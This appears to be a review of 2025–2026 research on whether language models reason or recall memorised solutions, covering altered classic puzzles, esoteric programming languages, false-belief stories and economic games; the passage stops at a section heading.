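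In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed the 13 in the chameleon puzzle to 15. The answer is now yes, because there are as many purple chameleons as yellow ones, so they can pair off and all turn maroon. This version must be far rarer in text than the original, but it is also much easier, so if a model does better on the original, difficulty can't be the reason.

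### Solving the hard puzzle and failing the easy one

Malek and colleagues made 97 such pairs by hand, changing as few words as possible. They gave both versions to ten models, and four people marked the answers. These are the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Original puzzle | Trivialised puzzle | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 61.9 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 55.7 |
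| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 28.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 27.8 |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 26.9 |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 13.4 |

All ten models solved the original puzzles more often than the changed versions, according to the paper's table and conclusions. The running text gives gaps of 9.1 to 54 points but reverses their direction at one point.

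o1 got 39 of the trivialised puzzles wrong, and in 22 of those it repeated the original puzzle's solution almost exactly. In one of these, o1 was told that a woman called Linda is active in the feminist movement and had to choose whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. It chose bank teller, explaining that two things together can't be more probable than one of them alone. That reasoning solves the famous original problem, which has different options. Random slips are unlikely to produce so many capture errors.

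A model can also reach the right answer by following the old solution, and scoring only the answers would not reveal this. On the changed chameleon puzzle, o1 went through the proof for the original, found that it no longer ruled out an all-maroon island, and answered yes without noticing that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off.

### Does the familiar wording cause the failure?

Malek and colleagues tested whether models fail the trivialised puzzles because they reason badly about easy questions in general. They changed the setting and vocabulary of 64 of the puzzles but kept the logic. In one, the chameleons became football fans. 31 support Spurs, 31 support Arsenal and 49 support Chelsea, and whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third.

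| Model | Original | Trivialised | Trivialised and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this test did better after the rewording. Some of the improvements were small (o3 solved about three more puzzles), and even before the rewording, o3 did no better on the original versions of these 64 puzzles than on the changed ones.

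Malek and colleagues also chose their items in a way that exaggerates the benefit of rewording. They told the writers of trivialised puzzles to check that large models still gave the old solution, and to try again if the models didn't. For the reworded puzzles, if the model that had rewritten a puzzle couldn't solve it, the team generated another. Choosing hard items for one condition and easy items for the other would produce a difference even if the wording had no effect. The scores therefore don't estimate how often an arbitrary change to a famous puzzle would lead a model to the wrong answer.

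Another comparison in the same data is harder to explain this way. Seven of the nine models did worse on the reworded trivial puzzles than on the difficult originals, even though the selection favoured the reworded puzzles. For example, o1 scored 59% on the trivial puzzles about unfamiliar things and 77% on the difficult originals. Some of the reworded puzzles may have been unclear, but the models probably succeeded on the originals partly because they had seen them before.

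### Does the reasoning change when the puzzle does?

For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, each with a new answer. They report that the best models were close to perfect on the originals. On the variants, o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

In some examples, models use a bad argument to justify the original puzzle's answer. In the original riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room full of fire, a room full of gunmen and a room full of lions that haven't eaten for three years. The lions are the safe choice because they must have starved. In the variant, the lions haven't eaten for three days. One model still chose the lions, arguing that after three days they would be dead or too weak to be dangerous.

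It is less clear how many of the errors were of this kind. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues analysed 50 chains of thought from open models and sorted the faulty steps into categories such as "unsupported assumption" and "insufficient evidence", but they had no category for steps that came from the original puzzle. Some of the official answers are also debatable. In one variant, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting its fur wet. The official answer is that the dog is bald, which a model can miss even if it isn't recalling anything.

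### Does a longer chain of thought help?

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models often notice a change to a familiar problem and then disregard it. They tested models on 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles built on ten basic ideas. One of the puzzles comes from Fibonacci, whose rabbits breed every month so that their numbers grow as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. The altered version makes the first pair "permanently infertile", so there is only ever one pair. A reasoning model decided that the rabbits must be temporarily infertile and worked out the Fibonacci numbers.

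They compared models with and without training or settings for long reasoning. On the altered puzzles, the accuracies were:

| Pair | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, off and on | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, off and on | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off and on | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.0% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off and on | 65.9% | 65.6% |
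| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30.2% | 38.4% |

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found the opposite. In their test, o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed. But those two models differ in much more than reasoning. Four of the pairs in the table offer a cleaner comparison because each is a single model with reasoning off and on. In three of those four, the model did much worse with reasoning on. However, the 80 puzzles are based on only ten ideas, so a few ideas that a model happens to find hard could greatly affect its score.

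Jang and colleagues also tested whether the models had understood the change. Another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each reasoning chain and judged whether they showed that the model understood the new condition. By this measure, Qwen3-32B with reasoning on understood the condition 96% of the time but got only 38% of those puzzles right. The test was lenient, because a chain passed if any part of it resembled a step in the correct solution. Even so, the result suggests that many of the errors happened after the model had understood the change.

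To see when the old solution took over, they compared each paragraph of a chain with the solutions to the original and altered problems, using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning:

contamination = paragraphs closer to the original solution / all paragraphs

Accuracy changed little until contamination reached about 40%, then dropped sharply. In chains that ended in a wrong answer, the reasoning models' contamination tended to rise as the chain went on. Some of this rise could be an artefact, since the solution to a trivial problem is short and any long chain will probably look more like the original problem's longer solution. But another experiment is also consistent with contamination growing as the chain continues. When Jang and colleagues cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning off at 2,000 tokens and made it answer, its accuracy rose from 29.6% to 51.5% on altered problems from the AIME, an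 American mathematics competition, but fell from 72.8% to 28.7% on the original problems.

Reasoning length alone doesn't explain the failures, because o4-mini did better on the altered mathematics problems at medium effort than at low effort. A long chain of reasoning may give a model more chances both to return to the familiar solution and to catch a mistake.

Errors in the reference answers weaken the mathematical results. One sample problem is to find all values of x other than 1 that satisfy (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The official answer is 3 or −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so a model that correctly answered 3 would lose the mark. Another is to find the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi), where the letters stand for the digits 1 to 9 and the first six are consecutive numbers. The official answer is 1/36, but (1×5×6 − 2×3×4)/(7×8×9) is 1/84. These errors penalise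 careful reasoning and may explain part of the reasoning models' poor results in mathematics.

### Could the model be correcting a typing error?

People misquote puzzles, so a near-copy of a famous problem with one odd word may well contain a mistake, and the most helpful response might be to answer the problem the person meant. On this view, a model that answers the original puzzle has made a sensible inference about the person rather than recalled a script.

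Some models treat the change to a puzzle as a mistake in its wording. When Jang and colleagues wrote that a puzzle was "not a Tower of Hanoi problem", referring to the puzzle about moving discs between pegs, a model took the "not" for a typing error. In one of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' variants, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and "randomly pick the clockwise direction". If they all walk clockwise, they can't collide. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4, the chance of a collision in the original puzzle, where each ant picks a direction at random. One of them explicitly reread the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". That is a reasonable way to read such a strange phrase, since nobody picks a specified direction at random.

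Other errors don't fit this explanation. In one of Malek and colleagues' puzzles, four people and their supplies, weighing 290 kg in total, have to cross a river. The boat carries 100 kg in the original puzzle and 300 kg in the altered one, so they can now all cross at once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights, noted that the total was within the limit, and then wrote that they couldn't all go together because the boat could only carry 300 kg. It proposed five crossings. It had used the new number, so it wasn't correcting what it took to be a mistake in the puzzle. In another puzzle, o1 explained that a chicken standing among some ducks was really a duck nicknamed "Chicken", which allowed it to give the original answer of three ducks. And when asked how many socks a man must take from a drawer to have one for each foot, o1 answered four, which is the solution to a different sock puzzle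 from the one Malek and colleagues had altered.

The wording of the changes matters too. Someone could easily type 15 instead of 13, but "permanently infertile" is hard to write by accident.

The reworded puzzles can't show whether a model errs because it recalls the old solution or because it treats the change as a typing error. A puzzle about football fans has no famous original with the same wording, so the model is less likely to do either. Both explanations therefore predict that it will do better.

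A more direct test is to tell the model that the wording is intentional. Jang and colleagues added a note that the problem contained no typing errors and should be followed as written. The best of the three versions they tried on Qwen3-32B raised its accuracy from 29.6% to 42.7% on the altered AIME problems, and from 30.6% to 40.5% on altered problems from MATH500, another mathematics set. The model scored 72.8% and 85.5% on the original problems. The note therefore closed about 30% of the gap between altered and original problems on AIME and 18% on MATH500. It had little or no effect on the original problems, so it wasn't simply making the model more careful.

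Suspicion of typing errors probably explains some, but not most, of the failures. The faulty reference answers also limit how high a model can score on the altered problems, so the remaining gap isn't a measure of script recall. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave five open models a broader set of instructions, which forbade memorised solutions and "standard" interpretations and told the models to read the problem twice and check their answers. Accuracy rose by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points, but the instructions were given together, so it is impossible to tell which of them helped.

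### Altered puzzles and the models of 2026

The models in these three studies date from 2024 and 2025. AI systems have since proved theorems whose proofs were not in any existing text, so the open question about current models is when they recall rather than infer.

*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) tested three small open models in a different way. It took public logic puzzles with only one solution and removed some clues so that several solutions were valid, including the original. A model that remembered the original solution should give it more often than the others. None of the three did so to a detectable extent. The original solution's share of valid answers was within 0.6 percentage points of a forecast that gave that solution no special weight, with a margin of error of about five or six points.

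This is evidence against recall of those particular solutions, but it has little bearing on the earlier failures. The original solution was still correct, so recalling it would have given the right answer, and a grid of names and attributes from a public puzzle is much less famous than the Tower of Hanoi. It is also unknown whether the models had seen the puzzles in training. Familiarity still matters in unaltered puzzles. *The Shared Word* (2026) found that both models and people did better on a set of Dutch word puzzles when the answer was familiar.

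### Rare programming languages

Researchers can also change how familiar a task is by asking for the same program in a different language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) contains 80 short programming problems, such as adding two numbers or sorting a list. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of five languages that programmers invented mostly for amusement. The problems solved in those five languages were all from the easiest of four difficulty levels. The prompt included the language's documentation, and in some conditions the model could run its program and revise it up to five times.

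This looks like a very steep frequency gradient, but the rare languages are also hard by design. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Someone who writes excellent Python would struggle with both, so the comparison with Python mixes frequency and difficulty. Among the five rare languages, the more common ones weren't consistently easier:

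| Language | Projects tagged on GitHub | Best score in the first study | Best score by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% | Not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

The last column comes from *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026). They gave the same problems to six agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs any number of times. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems across four rare languages, compared with at most 11.2% in any rare language in the first study. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, and the weakest agent, Kimi K2.5, solved 11.3%.

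In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly, then ran the result and fixed the errors. This counts as inference, because they had to work out what the rare language required and adjust when a test failed, but they still relied on their familiarity with Python. When Sharma and colleagues barred them from using another language to generate the code, GPT-5.4's score in Brainfuck fell from 79 problems to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27. Part of that drop reflects how easy it is to lose one's place in a long Brainfuck program, which would be a problem even if the language were common.

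Weaker agents needed more than a written description of the strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems on its own and 12 after reading the description. With a small library of working Python functions for building Brainfuck programs, but no solutions to the problems, it solved 64.

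## Do models reason about beliefs better in familiar stories than in unfamiliar ones?

No published study appears to have counted how often different kinds of belief story occur in training text and then checked whether models do better on the more common kinds. In the closest study, *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) searched the published training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 for the 192 passages about Sean, Anna and similar characters, and found none of them. This makes verbatim memorisation of those passages unlikely, but the search didn't measure how many similar stories the models had read. The evidence on beliefs therefore comes from comparing familiar stories with altered or invented ones, and researchers have judged which stories are familiar rather than measuring it.

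Some social stories would be easier to count in training text. In a well-known riddle, a boy is hurt in a car crash with his father, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate, he's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother. The riddle's wording varies little, so a researcher could search for it in an open training text, then give models a version that states that the surgeon is the boy's father. A model that answered "his mother" would be making a capture error. The same design would work for a stock case from medical ethics, such as parents who refuse a blood transfusion for their child, changed so that the parents agree.

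### The dispute over transparent containers

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's models could pass false-belief tests, and suggested that an understanding of other minds might have emerged in them. To avoid copying existing tasks, he asked an assistant who did not know the hypothesis to write forty new ones. According to Keller and Eisenmann, GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

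In one of Kosinski's stories about the contents of a container, the container holds ice cream but its label says "jam". Anna, who has never seen the container before, reads the label and is delighted to have found it, so she must love jam. GPT-4 solved 90% of these tasks, according to *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024). Ullman then made the container transparent. Anna can now see the ice cream, so that must be what she loves, but GPT-3.5 gave "jam" a probability of 95%. Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested this change more systematically and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time. Choosing at random between the two foods would have given 50%, so the models systematically favored the answer that fits an opaque container rather than merely losing track of the story.

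Ullman and Shapira took such failures as a sign that models rely on shallow patterns. But a model could also fail because it misunderstands containers rather than beliefs. To work out from the word "transparent" that Anna believes the container holds ice cream, a reader has to infer that people can see into it, that Anna looks at it when she reads the label, and that she recognises what she sees. Pi and colleagues wrote these steps into the story one at a time. They used 14 scenarios and had each model answer every version 20 times.

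| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| It is transparent and anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | Not tested | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | Not tested | 56% |

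Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference. GPT-4 did somewhat better when Anna looked at the container, and much better when she also recognised the contents. The last two versions are controls. They are about as long as the successful version and also describe a mental act by Anna, so neither feature can explain the whole improvement.

A model that always named the label would have been wrong in every version, so GPT-4 was using at least one relevant detail. Pi and colleagues conclude that it does more than match patterns but lacks a robust understanding of other minds. The lack of robust understanding seems at least as important, because GPT-4 usually failed to work out what Anna knew from what she could see. It could use a statement that she recognised the contents, but that statement leaves little to infer about her belief.

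The alteration may also be less trivial than it looks. Pi and colleagues note that people also did relatively badly on the transparent container test in a study by James Strachan and colleagues. A model's failure on a test that many people also fail is weak evidence that the model lacks something people have.

### Familiar and random stories of the same length

Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, directly compared a famous story with unfamiliar ones. In the famous story, Sally-Anne, Sally puts a toy on a bed and leaves, and Anne hides it under the bed. They generated the unfamiliar stories with a program that fixes a few key events and fills in the rest at random. Characters in these stories wander between rooms and see each other only when they are in the same one, and the model has to answer questions such as "Where does Bob think Alice is?"

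GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 both scored 100% on the Sally-Anne story. On random stories of the same length (five events), GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 scored 87%.

This is what we would expect if familiarity helped, but the two tests also differ in other ways. The random stories follow a person who walks around, while Sally's toy stays where someone puts it. Twelve students averaged 96% on stories from the program, so people don't find the task hard, but Getachew and Saparov did not use people's scores to match the two kinds of story for difficulty. The gap suggests that familiarity may help, but it doesn't show that accuracy rises with how often a story appears in the training data.

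In another experiment, Getachew and Saparov added characters to stories of 100 events, and the accuracy of GPT-4 and R1 on belief questions hardly changed. Stories that follow many characters are probably rarer than stories about two or three, so one might have expected accuracy to fall.

When models named a wrong room, they most often named the first room where the two characters had met. The right answer in the Sally-Anne story is also the first place, so the models may have been carrying over the usual ending. They may equally have stopped at the first relevant event they found. Separating these explanations would require stories in which the first meeting place differs from the usual answer.

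### What 41 models learned from text

The passages about Sean's book allow a closer comparison, because the false-belief and true-belief versions use nearly the same words. Trott and colleagues tested 41 open models on these passages in 2026, and 14 responded reliably to what the owner had seen. The most accurate models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, favoured the right container in 74.5% of the passages. The average over all 41 models was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. For comparison, 613 people each completed one passage and were right about 82.7% of the time.

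Larger models tended to do better, by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The amount of training text and instruction tuning made no reliable difference once the researchers controlled for size. In a supplementary test of seven larger models, all seven responded to what the owner knew, but the best scored 73.4%. None of these models was a leading commercial system, so the scores don't show how well current ones would do.

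Trott and colleagues also compared two endings for the passage. One states what the character believes, as in "John thinks the book is in the", and the other describes an action, as in "John looks for the book in the". Both people and models were more likely to name the book's old location after "thinks", even though the word doesn't indicate whether John saw the move.

The effect of "thinks" was about as large in people as in the median model (49th percentile), but the effect of what John had seen was larger in people than in any of the 41 models.

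It seems that a model could learn the effect of "thinks" from the contexts in which the word appears. Someone who is sure that Bo went to the store would normally say that Alex *knows* Bo went. Saying that Alex *thinks* so suggests that Bo may not have gone. A model trained on many such sentences could learn to associate "thinks" with a difference between what a person believes and what is true. This pattern is easy to learn through next-word prediction because the cue is a single word just before the answer.

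Because no single word marks the effect of what John saw, a reader has to note where the book was, who moved it and whether John was there, then connect these facts with a question several sentences later. Trott and colleagues suggest that this requires a model of the situation, which may be harder to learn from the statistics of language.

The models learned from text alone, so text is enough to produce an effect of "thinks" as large as the one in people, though people may acquire it differently. The failure of 41 models to match people on the other effect is weaker evidence, since a larger or better-trained model might succeed. A plausible explanation of the bias is that "thinks" often introduces a false belief in the training text, but the researchers did not count how often it does.

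### When the simpler story is the harder one

A model that reasons should do at least as well on the true-belief story as on the false-belief story, because the true-belief story has only one place to track. But a model that has learned how such stories usually end should do worse on the true-belief story.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found the second pattern in larger models. They gave the 192 passages to 17 open models and reported that accuracy rose with model size on false beliefs but fell on true ones. The wording of the ending made a large difference. "Thinks" helped models when the belief was false and hurt them when it was true, while wording such as "goes to get the book from the" had the opposite effect.

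Their accuracy figures for OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining are easier to interpret if we convert them into how often the model named the old place. That answer is right only when the owner missed the move.

| Model size | "Thinks": owner missed the move | "Thinks": owner saw it | "Goes to get": owner missed the move | "Goes to get": owner saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
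| 7 billion | 56% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 81% | 54% | 10% |
| 32 billion | 98% | 65% | 83% | 25% |

A model that only repeated the usual plot would name the old place 100% of the time in every column. The 13-billion-parameter model nearly does this after "thinks". It answered correctly for 94% of the false beliefs but only 19% of the true ones, so a test without a true-belief control would have greatly overstated its ability.

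The difference between the two columns in each pair shows how much the model's answer depended on what the owner saw:

response to knowledge = old-place answers when the owner missed the move − old-place answers when the owner saw it

For the 13-billion model, this is 13 points after "thinks" and 44 points after "goes to get", so the model used the relevant detail much more after the second phrase, even though the story was the same. For the 32-billion model, the figures are 33 and 58 points. The largest model therefore strongly favoured the old place but also responded most to what the owner knew. Its lower accuracy on true beliefs does not mean it had stopped using the details.

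Two things complicate the comparison. People also found the true-belief passages slightly harder than the false-belief ones, though the difference was far smaller than in the models, so something about the passages themselves may favour the original location. And the two endings differ in more than one verb. People usually get a thing *from* the place where it is, so "goes to get the book from the" may bias a model towards the true location as much as "thinks" biases it away.

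Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested whether the model's internal representation of the wording affects its answers. They recorded the internal activity of an instruction-tuned, 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 as it read the same passages with each ending, and calculated the average difference. Adding this difference while the model read a "goes to get" passage made it better at false beliefs and worse at true ones. Subtracting it from a "thinks" passage had the opposite effect. For each scenario, they calculated the difference from the other 11, so it could not contain that scenario's answer. This is good causal evidence that the wording shifts the model's answers in a similar way across different stories.

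#### When the bias appears

OLMo's developers saved copies of the models during training, so researchers can see when the bias develops. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested saved copies of OLMo 2 and Pythia on the same passages. Averaged over pretraining, the models did better on true beliefs than on false ones, as one would expect if they mostly named the object's real location.

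Late in pretraining, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's accuracy abruptly fell below chance on true-belief passages with "thinks" and, at about the same time, rose on false-belief passages without "thinks". In both cases, the model was giving the old place as its answer more often. After training on far more text, it had become more likely to answer as if the character in such a story were mistaken, which lowered its accuracy on the simpler, true-belief version.

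This is the closest thing to evidence that a model acquires a false-belief script. It could also mean that the model was learning what "thinks" usually implies, but that alone would not explain the improvement on passages without the word.

Rivière and colleagues ran a test, similar to Ullman's 2023 check, that helps to separate these possibilities. In one passage, David puts some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. Marta always knows where the wine is because she moved it, so a detailed script about an absent owner should not apply to her. But when the sentence began "Marta thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model favoured the garage.

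So the word "thinks" had an effect even where the usual plot gives it no support. The model was also more likely to choose the garage for Marta when *David* had missed the move, though David's ignorance has nothing to do with what Marta believes. Most likely, the model had learned to associate "thinks" with mistakes, and to loosely associate this kind of story with a mistaken character, but did not reliably attach the mistake to the right person.

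Rivière and colleagues then asked plain questions about the events. The model learned to report where the object was at the start and the end before it learned to answer the belief questions, as one would expect if it inferred beliefs from facts. It could also name the character who moved the object. But when asked who had put the object in its *first* location, it tended to name the mover again. So it often gave the right answer about where David would look for the wine but the wrong answer about who had put it there. A correct answer about a false belief is weaker evidence of inference when the model gets such a basic part of the story wrong.

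The amount of training text mattered too. Pythia models of similar size, trained on less than a tenth as much text as OLMo 2, stayed near chance throughout. But OLMo 2's extra text contained more of every kind of writing, so this comparison does not show that false-belief stories in particular made the difference. Kouwenhoven and colleagues propose testing this by pretraining a model on text with the standard false-belief stories removed.

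### Do reasoning models avoid the familiar answer?

Most of these models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, because the researchers compared the probabilities of the two containers' names as the next word. A model that first writes out who saw what might not be misled by the word "thinks".

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave belief tests to GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and a Claude model with its reasoning on and off. They wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because the original ones might have entered the training data. In one, Jake puts toys into a shoe box and writes the label himself, so he can't be misled by the words "nike shoes". In another, a friend tells Jake what is in the box before he reads the label.

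The reasoning models solved most of these. With reasoning on, Claude earned full marks on every question outside two of the stories. With reasoning off, it earned 70% of the marks on the same questions. At one point it claimed that the label would override Jake's memory of putting the toys in the box, but it corrected itself when the researchers asked why. de Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more robust at finding answers they could already reach, rather than giving them a new ability. Their result for Claude supports this, though the test was very small.

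No model fully solved either of the other two stories. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The flower is in plain sight when Adu comes back into the room, so the intended answer is that Adu will look on the suitcase. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. The other story uses a transparent bag and an aquarium, and only GPT-5 earned any marks on it.

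Claude's explanation looks like script recall, since Claude named the familiar test and then gave that test's answer. De Haan and colleagues prefer the explanation that the change is only obvious to someone who can picture the room. The answer is also partly due to the story's wording, which ends with the statement that Adu "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away" and doesn't specify whether the question is about the moment he walks in or a few seconds later. A careful person might well answer "the chest", but the researchers did not give these stories to people, so we can't tell how many would.

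An everyday story from the same study led to a similar mistake. A father asks his son to clean the kitchen, and a packet of flour bursts all over it. The father walks in and says how clean everything is, joking about a mess he can plainly see. Claude and Grok considered sarcasm but concluded that he hadn't noticed the mess. One story is weak evidence, but a model biased towards false-belief explanations would make this error.

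#### Better at false beliefs, worse at true ones

de Haan and colleagues also reprint results from an earlier study that used ParaphrasedToMi, a large set of reworded stories about moved objects. These results are more revealing than the small tests, because they separate false beliefs from true ones. The last column below adds the two accuracies and subtracts 100. If every wrong answer names the other place, this is the same response to knowledge as before. A model that always gave one answer would score 0, and a perfect model would score 100.

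| Model | False beliefs | True beliefs | Response to knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 | 44.5% | 70% | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 59.5% | 36.5 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37% | 35.5 |
| o1, high effort | 97% | 49% | 46 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 28 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 28 |
| QwQ 32B preview | 27.5% | 90% | 17.5 |

The non-reasoning models GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 leaned towards the object's real location. o1 leaned strongly away from it, getting nearly all the false-belief questions right but fewer than half of the true-belief ones. Its answers also depended more on what the character knew than GPT-4o's did, so it wasn't just giving a different fixed answer.

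o3-mini is the most striking case. Raising its effort from low to high took its accuracy on false beliefs from 62.5% to 99.5%, which looks like a great success for longer reasoning. But its accuracy on true beliefs fell by exactly as much, and its response to knowledge did not change at all. The extra reasoning made the model favour the usual ending without making it any better at telling the two kinds of story apart. For o1, higher effort did help with true beliefs, so this is not a general law of long reasoning. QwQ, another reasoning model, leaned the opposite way from both.

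Lower difficulty can't explain these results, since several models did much better on the familiar version than on the simpler control. The results still don't show a frequency gradient, because nobody has counted how often each kind of story appears in the training text. Training in reasoning might also make a model treat simple questions as trick questions.

### A test built to defeat shortcuts

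Most of the evidence so far comes from the answers that models give. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, also looked inside the models. They began with very short stories designed to make the usual shortcuts fail:

- Anna paints the cup blue.
- Ben paints the cup red.
- Carol sees Anna but not Ben.
- Carol thinks the cup is …

The answer is blue. The story mentions both colours, so a model can't succeed by copying the only colour it finds. The researchers also varied which painter came last, so a model that always gave the most recent colour would be right only half the time. The order affected the smaller models. Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters scored 87%, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on the order of the painters. Three models with 7 billion parameters did well in either order.

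Then Steele and colleagues changed only which painter Carol saw. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model switched its answer to the other painter's colour in 99% of cases, and Mistral, a model of similar size, did so in 99.5%. This counts as inference by the definition used here. As a control, they used stories that stated what Anna believed and added a sentence about who saw what. The answers to these stories hardly changed, so the models were not just reacting to any mention of seeing.

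Varying the order of the painters also provides a true-belief control, since Carol is right about the cup if she sees the last painter and wrong if she sees only the first. The 7-billion-parameter models did about equally well in both cases, even though every question contained the word "thinks". There was no sign that true beliefs were harder for them, as they were for OLMo 2 in the longer stories.

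#### Where the belief is stored

Steele and colleagues studied how models keep a belief separate from reality by giving them stories that state both, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They then copied small parts of a model's internal activity from one story into another and observed how the answer changed.

One part of the model's internal state held the colour. When the researchers copied it from a story about a red cup into a story about a blue one, the model answered "red". The same part worked for questions about what Anna believed and for questions about the real cup, so it didn't mark whether the colour was the one Anna believed or the cup's real one.

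A second part, active at the end of the question, selected which colour to report. When the researchers copied it from a story about a different object in a different colour, the model in every case they tested switched between the cup's real colour and the colour Anna believed it was. It did not answer with the other story's colour. Removing this part from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model reduced its correct answers about beliefs from 96% to 0%, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

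These models can therefore distinguish what a character believes from what is true, which counts against the idea that they only ever reproduce the ending of a familiar plot. But this distinction is a way of storing and reporting a belief, and it doesn't show how the model arrived at the belief in a particular story. A model could take the old location from a script and then report it through the same mechanism.

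The evidence for inference comes mainly from changing what Carol saw, and the stories make that inference as easy as possible by stating outright who saw whom. In the story of Sean's book, the reader has to work this out from who was in the room. The experiments also used a small set of templates, mostly about colours, and the internal tests covered models of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The results fit poorly with a simple frequency effect, which would make models do best on the most familiar kind of belief story. Models of modest size handled true and false beliefs about equally well in a bare story about painted cups, while a larger model failed most of the true-belief passages that resembled the classic test and ended in "thinks". The familiar plot may prevent a model from making an inference it could otherwise make, as the familiar wording of a puzzle sometimes does, but the stories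 differ in too many ways to be sure. A direct test would put a sentence such as "Sean sees Anna move the book" into both the classic plot and an unfamiliar one, and ask the same model about each.

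## In economic games, do models follow the payoffs or the published result?

Economic games suit this question better than stories about beliefs. The best move can be calculated from the payoffs, and economists have published so much about what people usually do that a model's training text almost certainly covers it. Researchers can change the payoffs until the best move and the usual move differ. A model that keeps making the usual move is not responding to the change in payoffs, which suggests recall, though a fixed preference could have the same effect. None of the studies below counted how often a game appears in training text, so they can detect a script but not a frequency gradient.

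In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the usual version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, such as 100 points, and a second player, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who wanted only points would accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers below about a third of the sum.

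### Four versions of each game

Bin Tareaf built SILICA, a set of five games, and ran it in August 2026 on twelve open models small enough for a single consumer graphics card. He wrote four versions of each game:

- the standard form
- the same payoffs with a new cover story and new names for the actions
- a new cover story with somewhat different numbers
- payoffs that no longer favour the published human result

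In the last version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns more than defecting in every round, whatever the other player does. In the last version of the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 points.

Bin Tareaf applies his sorting rule to the versions with changed payoffs. The rule's cut-offs are 70% for following the payoffs and 30% for following the script.

### When rejecting an offer pays 40 points

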